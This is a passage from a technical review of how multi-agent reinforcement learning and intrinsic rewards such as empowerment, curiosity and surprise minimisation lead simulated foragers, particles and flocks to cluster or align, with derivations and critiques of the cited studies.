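$$P(n) = (1-q_n)\prod_{c=1}^{n-1} q_c$$

By adjusting these probabilities, an agent can learn any mixture of short and long runs. The best mixture for a lone searcher depends on how soon an emptied target refills.

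The agents learn by Projective Simulation, an algorithm that stores a weight for each action in each situation. When an agent collects a target, the algorithm increases the weights of the actions that led to it. Training lasts 10,000 episodes of 5,000 steps, and the targets move to new random places before each episode, so agents cannot reuse knowledge of where targets were. All the agents end up with nearly the same policy, but parameter sharing cannot be the cause of grouping here, because each agent has its own policy and learns only from its own points.

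Muñoz-Gil and colleagues compared two rules for depletion. Under the rule they call cooperative, a collected target is empty only for the agent that took it, while under the competitive rule it is empty for every agent. "Private" and "shared" depletion would be more accurate names, since no agent does anything to help another under either rule.

### Two ways of searching

When the agents can see only a short distance, they search much like a blind agent. They mostly run straight but become more likely to turn once a run has lasted about as long as the depletion time. Their efficiency, the average reward per step, matches that of a single agent trained without vision.

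With private depletion, a depletion time of 4 and a tag time of 9, this behaviour reverses at a visual range of about 6. An agent with nobody in view now turns at almost every step, so it covers little ground. It runs straight ahead when a fed agent comes into view. Efficiency jumps at the same visual range and then levels off.

Under private depletion, agents run towards fed neighbours even below the switch, because the target beside a fed neighbour is still full for them. But they see such neighbours too rarely there for this to make much difference. The rest of the time, agents below the switch search for food themselves, while those above it wander on the spot until another agent finds some.

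The jump in efficiency also shows that the new strategy benefits each individual, which the predator–prey experiments never established for flocking. Under private depletion, agents affect one another only through what they see, so an agent that ignored its neighbours would receive the same reward as a blind agent, whatever the others did. Above the switch, that reward is lower than the others receive. So no agent gains by going back to the blind strategy, though a third strategy might do better than both.

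With a longer tag time, the jump happens at a smaller visual range, but efficiency after it is lower. Agents with long tags are easier to find, but many have already drifted away from the food, while agents with short tags are usually still beside it.

### From even spacing to clusters

Muñoz-Gil and colleagues measured grouping with the Clark–Evans index $R$, which is 1 for random scatter, lower for clusters, and higher when agents are more evenly spaced than chance would make them. Under private depletion, $R$ stays near 1 at short visual ranges, rises above 1 just before the strategy switches, and drops below 1 at the switch.

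The learned response to unfed neighbours explains the even spacing. At visual ranges below the switch, an agent that has just turned and sees an unfed neighbour usually turns again, whereas one with nobody in view usually continues. A longer visual range brings more neighbours into view, most of them unfed, so agents turn away from each other more often. Above the switch, agents respond to an unfed neighbour much as they do to an empty view. An unfed neighbour is less attractive than a fed one at every visual range, which is good evidence that the agents are following information about food and not looking for company.

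When depletion is shared, agents need a larger visual range before they switch to the collective strategy. A fed agent nearby is a poor clue, because it has just emptied the target for everybody. A fed agent further away can be a better clue, because an agent that moves one unit per step and starts more than $\tau$ units from the target arrives after the target has refilled. Following therefore becomes worthwhile only when agents can see further than about $\tau$. With a depletion time of 4, the agents did not switch at any visual range shown. With a depletion time of 2, they switched at a larger visual range than under private depletion, and they avoided each other more strongly before switching.

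Following others has a drawback even when it helps foragers find food. In *Collective learning from individual experiences and information transfer during group foraging* (2019), foragers that remembered good sites and shared information about them gathered at the richest ones, but the group left some of the available food undiscovered. This drawback is much smaller for Muñoz-Gil and colleagues' agents under private depletion, because any number of them can feed from the same target.

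The switch looks like a phase transition, an abrupt change such as freezing. In a true phase transition, the range of conditions over which the change happens shrinks towards zero as the system grows. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues tested whether this happens here by enlarging the world while keeping the densities of agents and targets fixed. They counted an agent as part of a dense group if it had at least five neighbours within 2.5 units, compared with about 0.4 if agents were scattered at random. For each size, they trained four sets of policies and ran them from 8,000 random starting arrangements.

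As the world grew, the visual range at which groups appeared converged to about 6.2 units. The interval of visual range over which the share of runs with groups rose from 10 to 90 per cent narrowed, but extrapolating to an infinitely large world left it about 0.09 units wide. The researchers therefore call the change a sharp crossover, not a phase transition. That conclusion depends on how well the extrapolation holds, because the remaining width is only 1.5 per cent of the visual range.

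Near the switch in the same test, agents with fixed policies sometimes formed dense groups and sometimes stayed scattered, depending only on where they started. Knowing everything each network computes would not be enough to predict which pattern forms, because the prediction would also require following how the agents' actions affect what the others see.

### Where the two search times are equal

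Muñoz-Gil and colleagues explain where the switch occurs by calculating how long each strategy takes to reach a target. They consider one walker among targets of radius $r$, with $\rho$ targets per unit area.

A blind walker moving in long straight runs sweeps a strip as wide as a target. It covers an area of $2r$ per step, so it meets a target after about $1/(2r\rho)$ steps. With 100 targets in the square, that is 25 steps. The walker starts at a distance $\tau$ from the target it has just emptied, because it moves one unit per step while the target refills. Allowing for this gives

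$$T_s = \frac{1}{2r\rho}\left(1 - B\,\frac{r}{\tau}\right)$$

with $B \approx 0.64$, a number that the researchers obtained by fitting simulations.

A walker using the collective strategy turns at every step, so it diffuses. With steps of one unit, its diffusion coefficient $D$ is 1/4. The model gives each target a circular territory of radius $b = 1/\sqrt{\pi\rho}$, its share of the total area. The walker wanders within the territory until it comes within a detection length $\lambda$ of the target, and then it dashes. This stands in for seeing a fed agent. The average time $T(x)$ from a distance $x$ obeys

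$$D\,\nabla^2 T = -1, \qquad T'(b) = 0$$

where the second condition treats the edge of the territory as reflecting, since a walker that leaves one territory enters another just like it. If every dash succeeded, $T(\lambda)$ would be zero and the solution would be

$$T(x) = \frac{b^2}{2D}\ln\frac{x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2-\lambda^2}{4D}$$

When targets are sparse, $b$ is much larger than $x$ and $\lambda$, so the second term can be ignored. To allow for dashes that miss, the researchers replace $T(\lambda)=0$ with $T'(\lambda) = T(\lambda)/\ell$. The reactive length $\ell$ is zero if every dash succeeds and grows as more of them fail. Since the slope at $\lambda$ is about $b^2/(2D\lambda)$, missed dashes add $\ell$ times that amount to the search time. Starting at $x=\tau$ and putting in the values of $b$ and $D$ gives

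$$T_c \simeq \frac{2}{\pi\rho}\left[\ln\frac{\tau}{\lambda} + \frac{\ell}{\lambda}\right]$$

The switch should come where $T_c = T_s$. The density $\rho$ appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

$$\ln\frac{\tau}{\lambda} + \frac{\ell}{\lambda} = K, \qquad K = \frac{\pi}{4r}\left(1 - B\,\frac{r}{\tau}\right)$$

Writing $w$ for $\ell/\lambda$ turns this into $w e^w = \ell e^K/\tau$. The Lambert function $W(z)$ is defined as the number $w$ for which $we^w = z$, so the detection length at the switch is

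$$\lambda^* = \frac{\ell}{W\!\left(\ell e^K/\tau\right)}$$

For $r = 0.5$ and $\tau = 4$, $K$ is $1.571 \times 0.92 = 1.445$, and $e^K$ is 4.24. With $\ell = 5$, the Lambert function at 5.30 is 1.36, so $\lambda^*$ is about 3.7. With $\ell = 8$, the Lambert function at 8.49 is 1.64, so $\lambda^*$ is about 4.9. The blind strategy is faster at shorter detection lengths and the collective strategy at longer ones.

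To compare the formula with their simulations, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues set $\lambda$ equal to the visual range. They chose $\ell$ by hand, using $\ell = 5$ for the environment with fewer targets and $\ell = 8$ for the one with more, and the resulting curves roughly follow the simulated boundaries. In the simulations, adding targets moves the switch to a longer visual range because blind searching remains efficient when food is plentiful. The density of targets cancels out of the formula, so it cannot predict this shift, which appears only because they chose a larger $\ell$. The formula also omits the number of agents and the tag time, although both affect how often a walker sees a fed neighbour.

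The assumption of sparse targets also fails. With 100 targets, each territory has a radius of 2.8 units, which is less than either value of $\lambda^*$. A walker would then be within detection distance of a target wherever it stood, so there would be no wandering phase for the equation to describe. With 20 targets the radius is 6.3, which is still not much larger than $\lambda^*$. It is therefore unsurprising that both worked values are below the visual range of about 6 at which the agents switched with $\tau = 4$ and 100 targets.

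Once $\ell$ is fixed, the formula predicts how the switch moves with the depletion time. For $\ell = 5$, $\lambda^*$ rises from 2.9 at $\tau = 2$ to 3.7 at $\tau = 4$ and 4.9 at $\tau = 8$. These values roughly agree with the simulated boundary across depletion times, which supports the explanation that agents switch when waiting for a fed neighbour becomes quicker than searching. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues present the model as a way to identify this mechanism, not to predict the exact boundary.

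### Other rewards, other senses

Foragers also learn patterns other than clustering. In *Development of swarm behavior in artificial learning agents*, López-Incera, Ried and colleagues (2020) varied the distance to food in a one-dimensional world, using the same learning algorithm as Muñoz-Gil and colleagues. In *Collective foraging of active particles trained by reinforcement learning*, Löffler, Panizon and Bechinger (2023) used real microscopic particles. In *Foraging Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Ritz and colleagues (2020) used food that kept moving. In *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026) evolved foragers that carry a store of food and can sense how full it is.

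| Study | What was rewarded | What was visible | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muñoz-Gil and colleagues | Each target collected | Other agents and whether they had just fed, never the food | Clusters |
| López-Incera and colleagues | Reaching food | Neighbours only | Cohesive but unaligned swarms when food was near, aligned swarms when it was far |
| Löffler and colleagues | Each step spent inside the food area | Food and neighbours, unless another particle was in the way | A flock on the way to food, then circling inside it |
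| Hahn and colleagues | Following a moving target | The target only part of the time, and other agents | Swarms that followed the target |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | The forager's own store at the end | Food patches and other foragers along nine lines of sight, and its own store | Gathering at patches, and clusters even when there were none |

López-Incera and colleagues' result shows how much the pattern can change while the reward stays the same. A likely reason is that an agent can reach nearby food while moving back and forth within the group, but has to keep moving in one direction to reach distant food. If it can see only its neighbours, one way to do this is to match their direction.

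### Particles that block each other's view

Löffler and colleagues used 30 silica spheres, each about six micrometres across and coated with carbon on one side. Heating the coating with a laser makes a sphere swim. A computer tracked the spheres, worked out what each would see in the half-circle in front of it, and steered it using a policy they all shared. Every ten seconds, the policy chose whether each sphere moved forward, turned left or turned right. Training took about 60 hours.

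The food was a virtual disc that reappeared elsewhere after giving out 1,000 points in total. When it moved, the particles travelled to the new place as an aligned flock. Löffler and colleagues explain this by blocked vision, since a particle that cannot see the food past its neighbours can follow them instead. But they found that at most 10 per cent of the particles, at the back of the group, had their view blocked. The others could see the food, and particles heading straight from one place to another will face the same way whether or not they respond to each other.

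The critic, which estimates future reward, provides some further evidence. It gave higher values to situations with many neighbours in view, even when little food was visible. It had therefore learned to associate neighbours with food, although neighbours were not part of the reward. This does not show how much the particles' movements depended on that association. Training another group whose particles could see through one another would have tested this, but Löffler and colleagues report no such comparison.

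Once at the food, the particles circled. All three actions include forward movement, so a particle cannot stop and has to keep turning to stay inside the disc. Chance determined the group's direction of turning during training, and the direction then stayed the same. A trained particle approaching alone already entered from the side that suited that direction.

When the experimenters removed the food, the particles still circled, each following those in front. This is stronger evidence that they respond to neighbours than their movement to new food, because no common destination could explain the pattern. Circling earned them nothing in this test, but the policy still responded to neighbours after the conditions that had made this worthwhile were gone. Li and colleagues' prey likewise kept aligning after the predators had gone.

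The particles also learned to avoid collisions, which the reward did not penalise. Particles in contact cannot change direction quickly, so they are slower to reach new food. Hahn (2022), in *Wegfindung, Entscheidungsfindung und Verhaltensanalyse in Multiagentensystemen*, reports a similar result for agents trained to stay close to a moving virtual food source. These agents learned to avoid collisions even though collisions disadvantaged them only indirectly.

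Agents rewarded for being close to the same moving point will gather even if they ignore each other, so the swarms in Hahn and colleagues' experiment are not by themselves evidence of social learning. Stronger evidence is that the agents learned to orient themselves by one another and found the target even when most of them could not see it. As in Muñoz-Gil and colleagues' simulation, agents got information from their neighbours that they could not get for themselves.

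### Hungry foragers group more

Chaturvedi and colleagues designed a simulation in which a neighbour can be a sign that food is near or that it is about to run out. Each patch of food gives out a fixed share of its contents per step, which the foragers on it divide equally. Foragers sense patches along lines that reach only 120 units and stop at the first object, so they can miss patches that are farther away, behind another object or between two lines.

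An evolutionary algorithm tested 300 foragers at a time among 400 patches. It gave each forager a slightly different controller and scored that controller by how much food the forager had stored at the end. A controller could therefore do well at its neighbours' expense, unlike the shared controllers in Olson and colleagues' first predator experiment.

To test whether the foragers were grouping or just meeting at the food, the researchers put ten trained foragers in a world without food patches. The foragers gathered until nearest neighbours were about 17 units apart, less than two body widths. When the researchers switched off the foragers' ability to sense each other, this distance stayed at about 36. It would be roughly 32 for ten foragers scattered at random over the starting area, so they showed no sign of grouping without this sense.

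How strongly the foragers grouped depended on how much food they had stored. When Chaturvedi and colleagues held every forager's store at a fixed level, foragers with smaller stores came together faster and ended up closer to each other. In the trained controller they examined, a network with 40 internal units, two units tracked the size of the store. They forced both units to the values that normally go with a low store and measured how long a forager took to reach a stationary one 50 units ahead. A forager with an actual store of 20 took 86 steps, down from 1,411. One with a store of 35 took 709 steps, but did not arrive within 10,000 without the intervention.

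Intervening on the units shows that they help cause the approach, which a correlation between their activity and the forager's movements could not have shown. But the size of the effect varied between training runs.

Chaturvedi and colleagues relate the behaviour to foraging theories in which an animal with large reserves avoids risks and one close to starving accepts them. They suggest that a hungry forager tolerates crowding because company shortens its search and makes its intake less variable. But the score was the average amount stored at the end, and the model has no special penalty for running out, so there is no obvious reason for the controllers to have evolved to treat risk differently when reserves were low. A simpler explanation is that a forager with a small store has usually failed to find a good patch, so the positions of others are more informative to it than to one that is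 already feeding well. Comparing how much hungry and well-fed foragers gain by approaching a neighbour would help to decide between these explanations.

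## Grouping learned from rewards the agent generates itself

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one computed only from what an agent observes during its lifetime, with no access to hidden properties of the environment. An agent might receive more reward when its actions have more effect on what it observes, or when it sees something it failed to predict. Unlike points for food and penalties for capture, these rewards don't depend on events that a designer has chosen to count. They can be defined without reference to food, predators or neighbours, so a group that forms under one looks like especially good evidence that nobody designed the reward to produce grouping.

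### Control over what comes next

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what it later observes:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A;S'\mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action in situation $s$, $S'$ is what it observes next, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first entropy is high when many things could happen next. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, so subtracting it leaves only the variety that the agent controls. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on the situation, not on what the agent actually does there.

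In Belikov's example, a grid cell from which four moves lead to four different cells has a value of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner where two of the moves fail and leave the agent in place, three outcomes remain and the value falls to 1.58 bits. For longer plans, $A$ becomes a sequence of actions and $S'$ the observation at the end. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes the quantity as the options "available and visible" to an organism, so an option that the agent's sensors cannot register does not count.

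A neighbour that moves erratically can lower an agent's empowerment by adding uncertainty the agent cannot control, while one that reacts reliably can raise it by giving the agent more to control. Belikov imagines two agents taking turns to send messages. If each always answers a given message in the same way, both can reach high empowerment, although the exchange achieves nothing else. *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* reports experiments with interacting agents in which empowerment was highest at a compromise between the agents' freedom and the constraints they placed on each other.

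Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, found a practical way to calculate empowerment for many agents that affect one another. They first predict how the group will move if no agent intervenes, and then work out how small changes in each agent's actions would alter every agent's later state. An agent's own influence on its future counts as signal, and the influence of the others counts as noise. When an agent senses a single quantity, such as its heading, their formula reduces to

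$$\mathcal{E}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{P\,\lVert F_{ii}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2 + N_i}\right)$$

where $F_{ii}$ lists how strongly each of agent $i$'s actions would shift its own later heading, $P$ limits the size of those actions, $\sigma^2$ is sensor noise, and $N_i$ is the disturbance from other agents. The disturbance depends on what the others might do, so the program adjusts each agent's range of hypothetical actions in turn until none could raise its own empowerment by changing it. That is a Nash equilibrium, but only among the hypothetical actions used for the measurement. The agents then move in whatever direction increases their empowerment, on the assumption that the others do nothing, and their actual movements need not be an equilibrium.

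The smaller of two tests joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent could twist only its own hinge and sensed only its own angle. A push has the most effect on a pendulum's later angle when the pendulum is balanced upright, so an agent maximising its own empowerment tries to reach that position. A much stronger agent tended to get there and hold the weaker one down through the tendon. Agents of similar strength could both get there, though each then generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated. When one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other reached the upright position even when it was too weak to do so alone.

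The larger test used 125 agents in a world whose opposite edges were joined. They moved at constant speed, and a Vicsek-style rule turned each towards its neighbours' heading. Each agent sensed only its own heading and could add some turning of its own. Without that extra turning, Vicsek's order measure approached 1 and average empowerment fell. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the measure stayed near 0, but the agents still formed two opposing streams within a band that wrapped around the world. In a version with 100 agents, all but one maximised the empowerment of a single leader. They aligned with each other, and the leader moved against them.

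The alignment rule suggests why. In a common form, it turns agent $i$ at a rate $J\sum_j \sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$, where the $\theta_j$ are its neighbours' headings and $J$ is the strength of the pull. If the agent shifts its own heading by a small amount $\delta$, the rule then changes that shift at the rate

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -J\,\delta\sum_j \cos(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

When all the neighbours are heading the same way as the agent, every cosine is 1 and the shift dies out, so the agent has little control over its later heading. When half are heading the agent's way and half the opposite way, the cosines cancel and the shift lasts. When all are heading the opposite way, the shift grows. This would explain why the leader opposed the flock. It explains the two streams less well, because Shah and colleagues think agents inside the band are probably almost perfectly aligned with their neighbours.

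Shah and colleagues conclude that seeking empowerment is enough to produce large-scale structure. But the simulated physics already aligned the agents, and the joined edges of the simulated space kept them from scattering, so the reward divided a flock that would have formed anyway. The agents also didn't learn, because a program recalculated their empowerment at every step. The researchers leave training agents with this reward to future work.

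### Keeping future views varied

In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) obtained a single aligned flock from a closely related principle, which they call future-state maximisation. The fifty agents are discs of radius 1 that move on an unbounded plane and can pass through each other. At each step, an agent either moves straight ahead by 8, 10 or 12 units, or turns 15 degrees left or right and moves 10 units. It sees through a ring of 40 sensors, each of which reads 1 if other discs fill more than half of the angle it covers and 0 otherwise.

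For each of its five possible moves, the agent works through every sequence of three further moves and predicts its view at each position, assuming that all the others keep going straight at normal speed. Each first move opens up to $1+5+25+125=156$ future positions. The agent chooses the move $\alpha$ whose positions offer the most distinct views:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha} |S_\alpha|$$

where $S_\alpha$ is the set of different views that can follow move $\alpha$. If one move leads to four positions with two different views among them, and another leads to four positions that all look different, the second wins by four to two. In a world that the agent could predict exactly, empowerment would be the logarithm of the number of distinct final views. Future-state maximisation also counts the views along the way.

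The agents stayed together and aligned, with an order of about 0.98, close to the value for starling flocks. Charlesworth and Turner attribute the cohesion to agents having the most freedom to rearrange their relative positions when they are near each other. They found the alignment more surprising, since the agents prefer variety. Their explanation is that the agents seek variety in the future, and an orderly flock gives them access to more of it.

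An agent's score depends on how close it is to others. An agent that can see nobody gets the same view, forty zeros, wherever it goes, so every move scores 1. A single disc at distance $d$ covers an angle of about $2/d$ radians, so it fills half of a 9-degree sensor only when it is within about 25 units. An agent that cannot get that close to anyone in its four steps usually has no reason to prefer one move to another. This fits what the researchers observed: agents broke up into subgroups if they started too far apart or too disordered. Agents also left the flock more often when they looked fewer than four steps ahead.

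Charlesworth and Turner also trained a neural network to copy the planner, using 10 million of its decisions. The flock it produced closely resembled the planner's, so a trained policy can carry out the strategy without searching through future moves. Because the network only learned to imitate the planner, the experiment does not show that agents would discover the strategy by trial and error.

In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (Turner, 2023), the agents maximised the entropy of their future views instead of the number of distinct ones. Fast agents with moderate turning formed aligned flocks, while other settings produced rotating or disordered groups that still held together. Cohesion required agents to look about three or more steps ahead and have roughly 10 to 100 sensors. With too few sensors, different positions look alike. With too many, every view is unique, so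 the agent has no basis for choosing between moves.

Turley and Turner (2026), in *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, made some agents weigh this variety against a preferred direction. Such an agent chose the action with the highest value of

$$\omega\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{M}) + S$$

where $S$ is the entropy of its future views, $\mathbf{v}$ its next velocity, $\mathbf{M}$ its preferred direction and $\omega$ the strength of the preference. In a group of 50, agents with weak preferences stayed with the others. When the preference was stronger, or the two preferred directions were further apart, the group split, and those who left went alone or took others with them. The agents were therefore staying for what the group offered them, and left when something else was worth more.

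The aligned flock and Shah's opposing streams both come from agents that keep their options open. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference partly to what the agents sense. In Charlesworth and Turner's simulation, an agent sees only its neighbours, which are a source of options and exert no force on it. In Shah's flock, an agent senses only its own heading, and its neighbours limit its options by pulling on it.

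### Seeking prediction errors and avoiding them

Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, did train agents by reinforcement learning. Ten agents with bodies modelled on newborn birds learned from camera images in a white room 60 metres wide. Each had its own networks, including a world model that predicted the next image from the current image and action. The reward was

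$$R_t = k\,\lVert \hat{x}_{t+1} - x_{t+1} \rVert^2 + c(a_t)$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is a compressed description of the next image, $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ is the model's prediction of it, $k$ sets the strength of curiosity, and $c(a_t)$ is a small negative amount for moving. An agent therefore earned most by looking at things that its own model could not yet predict. Bare walls soon become predictable, but other agents that are still learning do not.

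The agents first explored and spread out, then began to seek each other. After 1,000 episodes, the researchers stopped all learning and tested them. The Clark–Evans index, which is 1 for random scatter, was 0.22, compared with about 0.85 for agents choosing actions at random. In a grassy arena with trees and mountains in view, it was 0.40 for agents trained together and 1.19 for agents trained alone, so the attraction came from experience with groupmates. When the researchers cut the strength of curiosity to a tenth of its usual value, the agents grouped no more than agents choosing actions at random. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024) reports that artificial fish with curiosity rewards also developed collective behaviour and a preference for their own group over outsiders.

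Belikov notes that agents that seek prediction errors are known to get stuck in front of a source of noise. Groupmates may act much like that source of noise here. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that never stops learning will keep looking for unpredictable experiences, and they argue that a preference for familiar companions requires a limited learning period, like the one in which young birds imprint on a parent.

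Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2023), in *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, started from the opposite drive. Each of their agents has a model of how far away its neighbours should be, and it changes its heading to make its observations match the model. In the simplest version, the heading $\mathbf{v}$ changes as

$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt} = \pi\,(y' - \mu')\,\Delta\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

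where $\Delta\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ points towards the neighbours, $y'$ is the observed rate at which their average distance is changing, $\mu'$ is the rate the agent expects, and $\pi$ is how reliable it takes the observation to be. The model assumes that the distance always returns to a fixed value $\eta$. If the neighbours are further away than $\eta$, the agent expects the gap to shrink. If the gap stays the same, $y'-\mu'$ is positive and the agent turns towards them. If they are too close, the sign reverses and it turns away.

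Groups of 50 such agents travelled in one direction, circled a common centre or swarmed without order, depending on the settings. Raising $\pi$ moved them from parallel travel to circling, although groups were likely to break up when $\pi$ was very low or very high. The averages cover only trials in which the group stayed together, so they don't measure how often groups broke up.

These agents stay near each other because any distance other than $\eta$ surprises them. Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, set no such distance. They placed 100 simulated robots on a grid whose opposite edges were joined, and gave each robot 14 sensors that showed which nearby cells were occupied. A genetic algorithm evolved a pair of networks, one that chose actions and one that predicted the next sensor readings, and scored the pair only on prediction accuracy.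 All the robots used the same pair, and the score was averaged over the whole swarm, so it was not an individual reward.

The robots mostly clustered on small, crowded grids, and formed pairs and lines or spread out on larger ones. All these patterns hold still because the robots either block each other or turn on the spot, so each robot's readings barely change. Kaiser and Hamann call the result a "boring" environment. Spreading out was an easy way to score well on a large grid. With 100 robots on a 29 by 29 grid, a network that always predicts an empty cell would be right about 88 per cent of the time even if the robots were scattered at random. The best evolved networks typically reached 93 per cent.

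An agent that seeks prediction errors has a reason to approach unpredictable neighbours. An agent that avoids them can either leave those neighbours or settle into a predictable arrangement with them, and Kaiser and Hamann's robots did one or the other depending on how much room they had. Avoiding surprise alone therefore does not favour grouping. It led to groups when agents had little space to spread out, or when their models already predicted that others would be nearby.

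A reward can also combine the two drives. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes predictive information, which is the entropy of future observations minus the entropy that remains when the past is known. It is highest when future observations are varied but predictable from past ones. Neighbours that move steadily could provide such observations.

### Whether these rewards leave neighbours out

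None of these reward functions explicitly rewards an agent for being close to others, so by the wording of Li and colleagues' definition, none contains an aggregation incentive. But a reward defined on observations depends on what the agent can observe, and on Charlesworth and Turner's empty plane it can observe only the other agents.

Charlesworth and Turner acknowledge this dependence. They write that their model includes no physical interaction, "merely mutual visual perception between agents", and that it does not encode cohesion, alignment or the avoidance of collisions. This claim is most convincing for alignment, since the agents neither sense headings nor use them to score moves. It is least convincing for collisions, because the planner stops exploring a path as soon as it predicts one. A move towards another agent therefore loses all the views that would have followed, which amounts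 to a penalty. The claim about cohesion falls in between, because the rules set no preferred distance but leave an agent nothing to look at except its neighbours.

Turner defends the approach by arguing that models with cohesion and alignment written into them cannot easily explain why either arises. A principle such as keeping options open could explain this if it also helped animals survive. That is a fair reason to prefer the approach, but the simulations have no predators or food, so they do not test survival.

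The objection is stronger against Heins and colleagues, who say that cohesion emerges "without explicitly building behavioral rules or goals into individual agents". The expected distance $\eta$ works as a goal, and they write that building a bias into the agent's model produces terms resembling social forces. They present the older attraction and repulsion models as special cases of their own. Unlike those models, theirs derives the strength of each force from the agent's beliefs about its senses and lets it change as those beliefs do. This may better explain how animals adjust their spacing, but it does not explain why they want neighbours at that distance.

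Giving agents something else to look at would test how far grouping depends on an empty world, and Lee and colleagues' outdoor arena comes close to such a test. Trained agents there were roughly 1.2 metres from their nearest neighbours, compared with 2.1 in the bare white room, so the trees and mountains did not draw them away from each other. The index was higher outdoors, at 0.40 against 0.22, because it compares the agents' spacing with that of agents scattered at random. The outdoor arena was only 21 metres across, and ten randomly scattered agents would be about 2.9 metres from their nearest neighbours there, compared with 9.5 in the white room.

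Trees and mountains stay still, however, so an agent that seeks surprises has little reason to attend to them. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues raised each agent alone with one object that moved about at random. They later gave the agent a choice between that object and one of a different colour or shape, with both rotating steadily on the spot. The agents spent more time with the object they had grown up with, which shows that curiosity can lead agents to become attached to an unpredictably moving object that is not another agent.

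## What the environment and the training method contribute

Even when reward depends only on capture, prey can benefit from grouping if the rules of the simulated world make grouped prey harder to capture. Prey can also end up together without benefiting from it, for instance because the simulated world has only one good place to hide. A trained flock is evidence about its members' incentives only once researchers have distinguished between these possibilities.

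### Rewards that refer to neighbours

Durve and colleagues used one of the most explicit rewards, charging an agent one point whenever it had fewer neighbours in range than a step earlier. Simple geometry links this cost to alignment. If two agents move at speed $v$ with headings an angle $\phi$ apart, their positions relative to each other shift at every step by

$$2v\sin(\phi/2)$$

The agents moved 0.5 units per step and sensed others up to 1 unit away. Two agents that keep going straight stay in contact if they have the same heading, but lose contact within three steps if their headings are 90 degrees apart, because their relative position then shifts by 0.71 units per step.

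Agents had to learn only this immediate effect. Each kept a table of expected costs, updated by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,c - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where $s$ is the angle between its own heading and its neighbours' average heading, $a$ is the turn it makes, $c$ is the cost it then pays, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Later costs do not enter, so the discount factor is in effect zero. In one test, a single learner joined 200 agents already programmed to align. It began by losing neighbours on about half of all steps and ended at about one step in ten. It had arrived at its companions' rule, although it earned nothing for copying them.

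The environment made it easier for agents to stay together by aligning. It was a square with opposite edges joined and two agents per unit of area, so a circle of radius 1 held about six agents on average. An agent that drifted away from one group soon met another, and its penalty depended on how many neighbours it had, not on which ones. In open space, alignment alone would not have kept the agents together. The conclusion of Durve and colleagues, "to stay together, steer together", therefore depends partly on the agents being unable to leave the square.

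Brambati and colleagues removed the edges and used a cost $\mathcal{L}(d)$ that is lowest when the average distance to neighbours is 1. To weaken the penalty for crowding, they replaced $\mathcal{L}(d)$ with $\mathcal{L}(d+z)$. The agents still flocked up to a $z$ of about 0.6, where the cost is $-1$ at the best distance, $-0.915$ when neighbours are on top of each other, and close to 0 when they are far away. A crowding penalty less than a tenth as large as the penalty for isolation was enough to produce alignment, probably because parallel travel preserves distances. At $z=1$ the crowding penalty is gone, and the agents steered almost entirely towards their neighbours and formed a disordered swarm. If closer is always better, each agent keeps steering inwards, and agents on different sides of the group face different ways.

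One part of the learned policy came from the length of the time step. When the average distance fell below 0.2 units, the agents steered towards their neighbours, even though crowding was penalised. They moved 0.2 units per step, so two agents heading for each other could pass and end the step further apart. When the researchers cut the speed to 0.05 units per step, the effect largely disappeared.

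In *Dynamics and risk sharing in groups of selfish individuals*, Monter and colleagues rewarded 100 agents for having a small domain of danger. With $A$ for its area, the main part of the reward was

$$r = \frac{A_{\max}-A}{A_{\max}-A_{\min}}$$

and a second part penalised being too close to the nearest neighbour. This rewards company about as directly as Brambati's cost does. The agents gathered and began to rotate. When the crowding penalty set in at about one body diameter, the group circled a single centre, with a rotational order of about 0.6 on a scale where 1 means that everyone circles the same way. At 1.5 diameters it broke into several small vortices, and the order fell to about 0.1.

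Brambati and colleagues also tried a penalty based on the area around each agent, and their agents still travelled in parallel. The two teams' rewards differ in detail, but their agents' options differ more. Brambati's agents chose a mixture of aligning and approaching. Monter's agents sensed how crowded each of five sectors ahead of them was, but not other agents' headings, and chose between going straight, turning left, turning right and standing still. These senses and actions probably helped determine whether the group travelled or rotated, though neither team varied them while keeping the reward fixed.

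### Incentives in the predator's rules

The reward in *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does not refer to neighbours at all. Prey gained one point per step and lost 1,000 when caught, but the predator's random choice among nearby prey made company valuable. If $n$ prey are in range and the chosen one is caught with probability $q$, each can expect to lose $1000\,q/n$ points. Compared with being the only prey in range, being one of $n$ saves

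$$1000\,q\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

If $q$ is 0.1, one companion is worth 50 points, as much as fifty steps of survival, and four companions are worth 80. A designer could have created much the same incentive by rewarding prey for staying near other prey whenever the predator was close.

Such experiments can show whether agents discover a benefit the designer knows is there, but not whether predators in general make grouping worthwhile. Li and colleagues come closer to testing this because their predators learned, so any difficulty with crowds would have come from training. But their swarm-independent reward leaves open whether the prey benefited from being near each other or were only drawn to the same places.

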